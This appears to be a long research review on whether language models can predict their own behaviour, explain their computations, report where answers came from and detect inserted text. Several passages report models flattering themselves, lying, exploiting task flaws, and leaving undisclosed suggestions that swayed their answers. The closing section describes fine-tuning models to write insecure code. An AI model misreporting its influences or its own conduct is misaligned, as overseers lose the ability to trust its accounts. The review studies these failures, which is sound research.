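Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict one property of the reply they would give to a prompt, such as its second character. If the prompt asks for an animal and the model would reply "otter", the correct prediction is "t". The researchers then gave the model the prompt on its own and checked the prediction against its reply.

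Models showed little ability to predict their own behaviour without training, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each one on records of its own replies. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same records, so that both had the same information. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly predicted 48.5% of its own behaviour, while GPT-4o correctly predicted 31.8% of Llama's. GPT-4o correctly predicted 49.4% of its own behaviour, while the second model trained on its replies predicted 36.6%. Since both Llama and GPT-4o predicted their own behaviour better than another model did, the gap is unlikely to come from one model being better at prediction in general.

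A model that predicts itself well could still be relying on memorised facts about its old replies. Binder and colleagues tested this with a model that had learned to predict itself. They trained it further to change its ordinary replies, but gave it no new practice at prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions therefore partly followed the change, which would not have happened if the model had only memorised facts about its old replies.

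The ability was narrow. For some properties, mostly of longer replies, models did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. They had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a user's follow-up question would change their answers. The training also did not clearly improve their results on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

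### A near-copy as the outsider

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, any of which could make one a poor predictor of the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a nearly identical model. If the near-copy predicts the model as well as the model predicts itself, similarity is enough to explain the model's advantage over less similar predictors, without any special access to itself.

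They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

Song and colleagues then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a second preference from the probabilities of its answers. If models can access their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-copy. They used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

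Model A's answers matched its own direct preferences about as well as they matched those of closely related models. The correlation was weak even within a single model, never above 0.25, and it was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by about 0.03. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models' direct preferences were, a model matched itself slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in 4,000 texts, had the same result. Half of those texts were nonsense sentences or random words, so the models couldn't agree just by finding the right answer.

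This is a weaker challenge to Binder and colleagues than it may seem, because the prompts asked about English rather than about the model. A model that knows the rules of grammar can correctly name the better sentence even if it would be more likely to write the other one. The models also weren't trained to predict their own behaviour. The study does establish that beating a very different model isn't enough to show that a model has special access to itself.

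Lindsey argues that models do predict themselves better because they have access to the abstractions they have learned, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing. How much it matters that a near-copy could make the same prediction depends on which models a user wants to compare. The user could still use the prediction to judge whether another company's model would answer differently, as long as it is more accurate than that model's prediction, but couldn't use it to compare two versions of the same model.

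### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a benchmark of 796 items that models had not been fine-tuned on. They chose tasks without a standard answer, so that models would have to rely on their own arbitrary tendencies. Some items were ethical dilemmas, for which they generated 750 cases and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. Each model had to predict, without reasoning aloud, how it would choose after reasoning step by step.

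Naphade and colleagues report that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). However, they compared self-prediction with the average of the other models, which is easier to beat than the best of them. Their table appears to list how well each of ten models predicts in general, with a separate row for self-prediction.

| Task | Self-prediction | Average of the ten models | Best of the ten |
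|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of the reply | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| Predict the choice in an ethical dilemma | 69% | 62% | 70% |
| Identify which wording of a prompt produced a reply | 39% | 43% | 61% |
| Guess a secret word from clues | 94% | 95% | 99% |

Self-prediction scores above the average on the first two tasks but not on the other two. The best model scores higher than self-prediction on all four. The dilemmas are the most interesting result, because the models disagree about them and self-prediction is 7 points above the average.

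In a separate test, GPT-5.2 forecast the choice it would make after reasoning. The forecast was closer to its actual choice than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking for a forecast may simply make the model answer more carefully, and another model's careful answer might have been just as close.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of predictions, such as how often a feature will appear in a model's replies and whether a change to the prompt will alter its answer. Strong models made simple mistakes. For example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to the prompt would not change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine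 of ten runs and Gemini did so in all ten.

Raw accuracy can hide such failures. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model predicted than a simple rule like this. The models they tested did somewhat better than the rule, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct predictions, raised the overall score of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

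The improvement did not depend on a model predicting itself. On one task, estimating how likely a change is to alter an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did after training. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage for self-prediction on the same task, so the result depends on the pair of models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the predictor's capability matters at least as much as whose behaviour it predicts.

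### Explanations that any model could give

A model may also know something about *how* it reaches an answer, but general knowledge can easily pass for this kind of self-knowledge, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude for its method, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

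Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Any model trained on similar text could describe the school method, whatever its circuits do. The explanation is a correct general belief about addition and a poor description of this model. (The tools capture only part of the model's computation, so they can't exclude that some carrying also takes place.)

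Other explanations do contain information specific to the model that wrote them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to altered versions of the question. It then replaced the explanation with one written for the same answer by a model from another family. Models' own explanations helped more in all five families tested, even though some of the substitutes came from highly capable models. In one example, about an employee whose education and length of service had changed, all five predicting models were right with the model's own explanation and wrong with the substitute.

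This is a useful form of self-advantage, but the comparison is weakened because the model that wrote the substitute explanation had to justify an answer it might not have given, and could only guess at the reasons for it. A model's explanation can also show how it weighs education against experience even if the model doesn't know that others weigh them differently.

#### Training a model to explain its own computations

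Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used measurements of a model's internals as the correct answers. In their first task, they trained an explainer model to describe a *feature*, a direction in the hidden states that responds to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. They inserted the feature into the explainer's input in place of a word. All the features came from Llama-3.1-8B.

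They scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 by how well they agreed with reference descriptions. They also tested the trained explainers on complete hidden states, which were not in the training data. For these, they scored how well each description predicted which words would activate the state.

| Explainer | Features | Complete hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
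| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the post-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues call this privileged access, because the model beats Qwen and a related Llama model almost nine times its size. But it does not clearly beat its previous version, so similar models can share this access. The researchers propose that an explainer does well when its hidden states resemble those of the model it explains. This fits their finding that the larger Llama did much better after they trained a layer to translate the smaller model's hidden states into the larger model's format. The table shows the scores with this training; without it, they were 63.9 and 12.6.

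In two further tasks, explainers predicted how Qwen3-8B's output would change. In the first, Li and colleagues replaced part of Qwen's hidden states for a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding part for "Rome is the capital of". Qwen predicted the outcome exactly in 64% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 54%. In the second, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked what would happen to the answer without it. Qwen was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5% on the first task and 9% on the second.

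The large gap on hints is surprising because Binder and colleagues found no advantage in predicting the effect of hints. The results could differ because Li and colleagues trained their models on exactly this kind of question, and the answer was a single letter. Qwen could therefore succeed by working out which letter it would choose without the hint and comparing it with the hinted one.

### When a model simply produces the answer

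Binder and colleagues suggest that their models did something similar, which they call *self-simulation*. To predict the second character of its reply, a model internally computes the reply it would give if it received the prompt directly, then picks out that character. This would explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, since the same altered weights produce both. It would also explain the failures on long replies, which a model can't work out before it starts to write.

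Self-simulation gives a model information about itself. An outsider with different weights can't run the same computation, so the model can have a large advantage in predicting its own behaviour. But when the model that always picks 53 is asked for the last digit of its pick, it computes 53 and answers 3. It can do this without representing 53 as a habit, and without any information about whether other models would also pick 53.

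An experiment by Naphade and colleagues comes close to this case. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with labels chosen at random from a list of 50. After training, the model was better at predicting its label when asked what its first word would be, although the training had included no questions about itself. An outsider could not have worked out these random labels. But the researchers restricted the model's output to the 50 labels, so it could have succeeded by answering the original question instead of predicting its answer. Its success therefore doesn't show whether it could tell that the labels were peculiar to it.

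Self-simulation may mislead a model about others. If it answers "What would Gemini pick?" by simulating itself, it will say 53 again, which would be right for itself but probably wrong for Gemini. A model that predicts its own behaviour better than other models can may therefore still not know how it differs from them.

### Predicting how other models differ

A stronger test asks a model to predict both its own behaviour and that of other models, and scores the difference. Suppose $\hat{y}_i$ is how often the model expects to behave in a certain way in situation $i$, and $\hat{g}_i$ is how often it expects other models to do so. The measured rates are $y_i$ and $g_i$. A model that knows what is particular to it should show a positive correlation across situations between

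$$\hat{y}_i - \hat{g}_i \quad \text{and} \quad y_i - g_i.$$

A model can't pass just by knowing what AI models generally do, because that knowledge raises or lowers its predictions for itself and the other model together. Simulating itself isn't enough either if it uses the result to predict every model, since the predicted difference is then always zero.

Blandfort and Pawar ran this test in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), as part of a study of 12 models. They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pressure, lying and exploiting flaws in a task. For giving in to pressure, each situation was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The models predicted their own rates and, separately, those of "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the model's own measured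 behaviour.

| Information given to the model | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact questions used in the evaluation | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. Some of the answers weren't really estimates. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, but it sometimes did.

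Blandfort and Pawar then correlated the predicted differences with the measured ones for six smaller models. They tried two wordings with a description of the situation and two with the exact questions. The four correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero. The models answered differently about themselves than about AI in general, but that difference was unrelated to how they differed from other models.

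This result could mean little if the models all behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation was particular to each model. The share was only about 4% for accuracy across academic subjects, but about 97% for evaluations in which models act as agents under a set of rules. A model could therefore have known a great deal about itself in the agent evaluations. However, the models saw only the opening of these long interactions, and even a model that knows itself well may not be able to predict how a long interaction will go.

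Blandfort and Pawar also asked six models to predict one another by name. When the models saw the exact questions about academic subjects, their predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with actual accuracy for themselves and 0.21 for other models. This gap is doubtful evidence of self-knowledge, because the predictions about other models fitted the predictor's own results better (0.28) than the named model's (0.21). A model that reads a question apparently starts to solve it, and its success or failure influences its prediction for whichever model the prompt names, which is the mistake that self-simulation would produce. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also nearly vanished, to 0.03, on the questions that Blandfort and Pawar had reserved for the final test.

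Across all evaluations in the final test, a model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Private self-knowledge may still contribute a little. After controlling for the average behaviour of other models, self-predictions made with the exact questions correlated at 0.12 with the model's behaviour, which is statistically distinguishable from zero. But a model could also get information that this average lacks by reading the questions carefully.

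Records of past behaviour did help, but models gained no special advantage from reading their own. Self-prediction rose to 0.19 when a model had its own record from other situations. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the same models from the same records. When the six smaller models read each other's records, they predicted each other as accurately as they predicted themselves.

The study detected no improvement in newer and larger models. On four evaluations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, than for the smaller models. The uncertainty range for this difference is −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

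Models consistently predicted better behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, and this was the main difference between the two kinds of prediction. Where a high rate was harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves, by about 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation and by 9 points when they had the exact questions. Where a high rate was desirable, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

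Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach the missing knowledge. In one set of training examples, the model had to predict how many more or fewer times out of 100 it would answer yes than a typical language model would. Across their training experiments, fine-tuning improved the kind of prediction a model had practised. But it also changed the behaviour being predicted, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning. A model that had learned to predict single replies did not get better at predicting its general tendencies, and the gains did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

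## Telling what it was given from what it already knew

Models are poor at predicting how they will behave in new situations. Reporting where an answer came from might be easier, because the model has just produced it. The answer may depend on text in the prompt, such as a pasted document or a user's guess, or on the model's *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can state from its weights alone. If a model calls Tokyo the capital of France because a document did, another model given the same document might well do the same, so the answer reveals little about either model's training. An answer from parametric knowledge can be one that every capable model shares, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or a falsehood that someone implanted by fine-tuning. If a model correctly reports that it already knew an answer, that rules out the prompt as the source but doesn't show whether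 other models would agree.

Researchers can check this kind of self-report more easily than most others. They can test whether an answer depends on a document by deleting the document and repeating the question, whereas testing whether a belief depends on a model's training would require training the model again.

### Removing the suggestion

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turned this into a scoring rule. Suppose a user's suggestion points to the answer $a_s$. The model answers once with the suggestion in the prompt and four times without it, and $c$ is how many of those four answers match $a_s$. The suggestion is *influential* if the answer given with it is $a_s$ and $c \leq 1$. It is *non-influential* if that answer is not $a_s$, or if $c \geq 3$. The researchers leave out cases where that answer is $a_s$ and $c = 2$.

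For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and suggest Sydney. If the model answers Sydney, but answers Canberra all four times it is asked without the suggestion, the suggestion was influential. If the user suggests Canberra and the model would have answered Canberra anyway, the suggestion was non-influential, even though the answer agrees with it.

The prompt told each model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". Zhou and colleagues scored these lines by *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often the model credits information that influenced its answer and how often it leaves out information that didn't. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, as does one that credits everything or guesses.

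Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Six of them show the range.

| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
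| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models mostly made *omissions*, meaning a suggestion changed their answer and they didn't mention it. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 disclosed more, but also made many *false attributions*, crediting suggestions that hadn't changed their answers. Suggestions rarely changed these models' answers, so each model's omission rate is based on only 126 to 396 cases in which one did.

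The same model can do well or badly depending on how it receives the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of influential user suggestions. It credited 92% of influential answer keys placed in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) and none of the non-influential ones. When a more neutral note replaced the answer key, it credited nearly every note, influential or not, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.52. GPT-5 never credited the answer key, though the key was influential in only eight cases.

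Anyone can apply the rule of crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and on the smaller open models that Zhou and colleagues went on to train, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89. It works for wrong suggestions, because a model rarely repeats one unless the suggestion influenced it, but it fails when the suggestion is right and the model may have known the answer already. Answers that match the suggestion are therefore the harder test, and on those the frontier models again scored only 0.50 to 0.66.

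### Training on the answers a model would otherwise have given

Zhou and colleagues then trained models to disclose influence, using a method called CREDIT. A model answers questions with and without a piece of information, and the removal test determines whether the information was influential. The researchers correct only the last line of the response, so that it names the information if it was influential and reads "none" otherwise, and fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. This requires no human labeling. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, output from tools such as web search, and answers from another AI.

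| Open model, user suggestions | Balanced accuracy before | After | Omissions after | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

These scores come from only 105 questions, so the gain for Qwen3-14B is borderline. On the 1,708 questions that the frontier models answered, the first three models in the table reached 0.79 to 0.81 after training. On the 105 questions, their scores for answers that agreed with the suggestion also improved, from a range of 0.49–0.68 to 0.74–0.82. The models therefore learned to do more than check whether an answer agreed with the suggestion.

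Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when the researchers trained it on the same final lines in shuffled order, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name information only if the answer would change without it. In another version, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its step-by-step reasoning, which users didn't see. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answers still scored 0.50.

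The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of information. The table shows Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy, and an asterisk marks the kinds that neither training set included.

| Where the information came from | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
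| A tag labelling the answer as verified* | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| A user who claims to be an expert* | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| A note in the system prompt* | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting tools, because it had learned to name either "your suggested answer" or nothing. Training on four kinds of source helped with two new kinds, though the gains shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts. It barely helped with system-prompt notes. It also helped with longer passages arguing for wrong answers to science questions, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. When a prompt contained two sources that disagreed, three trained models scored 0.75 to 0.79, up from 0.61 to 0.67. But in those prompts, the two Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8 to 9% of the cases where it influenced them.

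Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models introspect. To judge whether a suggestion mattered, a model has to estimate what it would have answered without the suggestion, and the question's general difficulty is a good guide to that. The researchers didn't train a second model on the first one's labels, so the self-advantage is unknown. CREDIT did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, but that comparison doesn't involve another model either.

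The removal test can miss a document's influence when the document states something the model already knows. Deleting the document then leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model may have copied the answer from it. Only evidence from inside the model could show whether it did.

### Whether hidden states show the source

One way to get that evidence is to force a model to use one source and train a probe on its hidden states. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, first checked which names from Wikipedia passages a model could recall without the passage. They deleted the names it could recall, so that it had to complete a sentence from memory, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to take them from the text. Probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters distinguished the two situations with a score of up to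 0.96 out of 1, while classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68.

However, the prompt contained the name in every case of one kind and in no case of the other, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the model was repeating a word from the prompt. The text classifiers would have missed this, because they relied on typical vocabulary and didn't test whether the answer appeared in the passage. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a related problem with its own method, which compares a model's internal computation on documents from its training text with its computation on new ones. An average difference between the two groups doesn't show which source the model used for any single answer.

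### Editing a model's record of the conversation

A probe also can't show whether the model uses the same information when someone asks it for its source. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Context or Knowledge* by editing the *key-value cache*. For every earlier token, a transformer's cache stores two lists of numbers at each layer, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them each time it processes a new token. The *key* helps determine how much a later token draws on that position, and the *value* is the information it gets from there. The same words can leave different numbers in the cache depending on what came before them. For example, "What is the capital of France?" leaves different entries after a sentence about France than after a sentence about snow.

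Afendulev and colleagues gave four OLMo and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a factual question. They had already checked that the models knew the facts. The researchers told the models to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted what the models knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model whether its source was "context" or "knowledge". The last column of this table adds the verdict that Zhou and colleagues' removal test should give.

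| Document, when the question is the capital of France | Answer | Reported source | Would removing the document change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | Context | No |
| The capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | Context | Yes |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Paris | Knowledge | No |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills | Paris | Knowledge | No |

A model could produce these reports in at least three ways. It could reread the document when asked for the source. It could compare its answer with what it knows and conclude that "Tokyo" must have come from elsewhere. Or it could use a trace left in the cache by its earlier work on the question.

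To test for rereading, the researchers deleted the document's cache entries after the model had answered, or replaced them with another document's, and left the entries for the question and answer unchanged. None of the four models ever changed its report. A model that had answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" when the document in its cache was now about Canada, although it could quote the new document correctly. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory still reported "knowledge" after the researchers inserted a document stating that answer.

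They then did the reverse, using two runs in which a model had given the same answer to the same question, one with a supporting document and one with an irrelevant or neutral one. They copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document in place. The report changed to match the copied entries in 100% of cases for all four models. It never changed when the copied entries came from a run with the same kind of document. The words of the answer were identical throughout, so comparing the answer with general knowledge can't explain the reports either. With Wikipedia paragraphs as documents, the reports followed the copied entries in at least 97% of cases.

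The researchers used only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and report. These made up 92 to 100% of runs in most conditions and about 81% in the worst. The perfect scores therefore describe how clear reports arise, not how often models report correctly.

The trace is also simple enough to adjust directly. For the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues averaged the difference in cached values between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents. They added or subtracted this direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$ on new kinds of fact:

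$$v' = v \pm \alpha d.$$

At $\alpha = 3$, this reversed 98.9 to 100% of reports, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. The models had already written their answers, so only the reports could change.

### Evidence that was available or evidence that was used

The trace could record that the model took its answer from the document, or only that the document contained the answer. In natural conversations these usually coincide. They can differ when the document states something the model already knows, such as that the capital of France is Paris. The models reported "context" in this case, although they would have answered Paris without the document. Zhou and colleagues would count that report as a false attribution. But it may still be accurate, because the model may have read the answer from the document despite already knowing it, as people sometimes do.

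Copying only the question's entries changed 75 to 100% of reports in three of the four models, while copying only the answer's changed at most 3%. The model computes the question's entries before it writes its answer, and much of the trace must therefore exist by then. It may record either what evidence is available or which source the model is about to use.

Another experiment ties the trace more closely to which source the model uses. Afendulev and colleagues applied the same direction while the model was reading the question and answering. They always steered against the prompt, towards memory when it favoured the document and towards the document when it favoured memory. Between 51 and 85% of answers switched source, depending on the model and which way they steered. Random directions switched 24% in one of the four conditions and at most about 4% in the others. But information about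 what a document contains could also affect which source a model chooses, so this doesn't settle the question.

The researchers also tried to isolate use by keeping a false document fixed and changing the instructions, so that the model followed the document in one run and its memory in the other. The resulting direction changed many reports from "context" to "knowledge", but in Qwen3-8B it almost never did the opposite. The answers also differed between the runs, so the direction may partly reflect the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris". Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records availability, use or both. (Belief dominance, the earlier measure of which answer prevails in the hidden states, doesn't identify an answer's source either.)

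Another model could have given all four reports in the table by checking whether the document contained the answer. The cache experiments show that these models produce their reports differently, but they don't show a self-advantage.

### Remembering whose word it was

A model can also lose track of who said what in a conversation. In psychology, *reality monitoring* is the human ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and repeated the second. In others, it received only the first word and made up the second. The model then had to say whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

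When asked immediately, all six models recognised their own words 100% of the time. These scores are weak evidence of recognition, because the prompt in those trials visibly lacked a second word, and a model that called every word its own would also score 100%. Gemma 3 12B partly did this in one version, calling about half of the user's words its own. Some mistakes began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of repeating the user's.

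In a second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Accuracy averaged 48% for the model's own words and 66% for the user's. Without feedback on their answers, the models scored 38% and 76%, which average to 57%. A model that attributed every word to the user would average 50%. Most models could barely distinguish the sources and tended to say that a word was the user's. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose results correspond to roughly 80 to 85% accuracy after removing any preference for one answer.

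Feedback after each answer helped Llama slightly on the shorter lists, but on those lists its confidence became misleading, tending to be higher for wrong judgements than for right ones (AUC 0.34). Gemma 3 12B began to give systematically reversed answers. Across all six models, feedback raised accuracy on the models' own words and lowered it on the user's words, to 57% in both cases.

A technical setting may explain some of the failures. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with a program called Ollama and kept its default limit on how much text a model can take in. Ollama's *Context length* gives defaults from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the machine's graphics memory. With a low limit, the prompt might no longer have included the first word pairs. If the whole conversation fit, the failures are striking, because anyone who reads the transcript can see who supplied each word.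 For the same reason, no model could show a self-advantage on this test.

### Disowning an inserted word

A model that can't check who wrote a word could still estimate whether it *would* have written it, which takes knowledge about itself. Researchers can test for this knowledge by writing part of the model's reply themselves, called *prefilling*. Lindsey did this in the experiment with the word "bread". Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word unless Lindsey had first injected the matching concept.

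Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of a sentence and a random word. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading each sentence, then filled in the random word as its reply. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, nor did injecting the right concept only after the inserted word. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't simply changed how it read the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most of the other Claude models. When the model accepted a word as its own, it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

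G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, traced a similar judgement in Llama-3.1-70B without injecting anything artificial. When asked to think of a food and describe it, Llama largely settles on a food before it writes its first word. G. and Lindsey began its reply with "Haggis is", and Llama later reported that somebody had prefilled the reply. They then replaced the cache entries for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability that Llama reported a prefill fell below 1% in four of the five subjects they tested this way, and to 16% in the fifth. When Llama had chosen its own topic and they swapped in entries from a request for a different one, it wrongly reported a prefill in all eight subjects, for at least some timings of the swap.

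The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the reply, just before Llama gave its verdict. Llama apparently stores an intention while reading the request and compares it with the reply only when asked. Afendulev and colleagues studied reports of where an answer came from, and these also depend on cache entries from before the question about the source. But in their study, the entries for the original question and answer were enough to determine the report, and changing the document made no difference.

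G. and Lindsey also found a signal specific to each model. When five models from different companies read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, each model was more certain about the next word in its own text than in any other model's. However, Llama didn't use this signal to reach its verdict about prefilling. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers limited the cache swap to the directions that represent surprise and uncertainty.

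Newer models detect some insertions in more ordinary conversations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not preferred. When asked whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9 to 35% of these cases, depending on where the insertion was, and never when the text was its own. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

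Opus often went back to its usual preference without recognising the insertion, including in 28% of cases where Wang and colleagues had made up a whole earlier reply. The preference influenced what Opus did next but not what it reported.

In longer transcripts, models also relied on clues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added, and removing those tags changed its answers considerably.

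### Why the information rarely reaches the user

Afendulev and colleagues found clear source reports in nearly every run, while the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested did little better than chance. Differences between models can't fully explain these different results, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. It almost always gave the expected report in the first study, but in the second, before training, it credited none of the user suggestions that had influenced it.

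Afendulev and colleagues told the model to use a relevant document, then made it choose between two words. Zhou and colleagues let it write its own attribution, often about a suggestion from a user who was unsure. They also scored "context" as wrong whenever the model would have given the same answer without the information. This scoring would penalize a model that tended to report that the answer had been available, and Qwen3-8B's results for tool outputs fit that pattern. It credited 94% of the outputs that influenced its answer, but also 49% of those that made no difference.

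User suggestions need a different explanation, because Qwen3-8B credited almost none of them, whether or not they influenced its answer. Its cache may contain a similar trace after a suggestion, but nobody has tested this by transplanting the cache. Missing information isn't the only obstacle, because the version trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning often identified an influential suggestion there and then left it out of the final answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend that users rerun the model without each piece of information, instead of relying on its account, when a lot depends on the answer.

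## Tracing beliefs to the training that produced them

If an answer didn't come from the prompt, it came from the weights, which were set by training. To attribute a view to its particular training, a model would have to determine that some part of that training produced the view and that another competent developer would probably have left that part out. Such a claim is hard to check when the model absorbed the view somewhere in trillions of words. Researchers therefore use fine-tuning to add a habit or fact whose cause they know, and then ask the model about it.

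### Habits that nobody described to the model

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without ever describing the habit. The habits included preferring a gamble to a smaller, certain reward, writing code with security holes, and playing a game in which the model had to get the other player to say a secret word. After training, the models described their habits fairly accurately in new conversations that gave no hint of them.

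Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on Gemma and Qwen models. In one question, they told the model that researchers had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. This question supplies the cause, so the model only has to name the habit. Other questions, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety, don't mention training. Correct answers to either kind of question show that a model can describe its habit, but not that it could have traced the habit to fine-tuning.

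Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to know how small a change to the model is enough. They used an *adapter*, a small trainable addition to a frozen weight matrix $W$, so that a layer with input $x$ computes

$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x.$$

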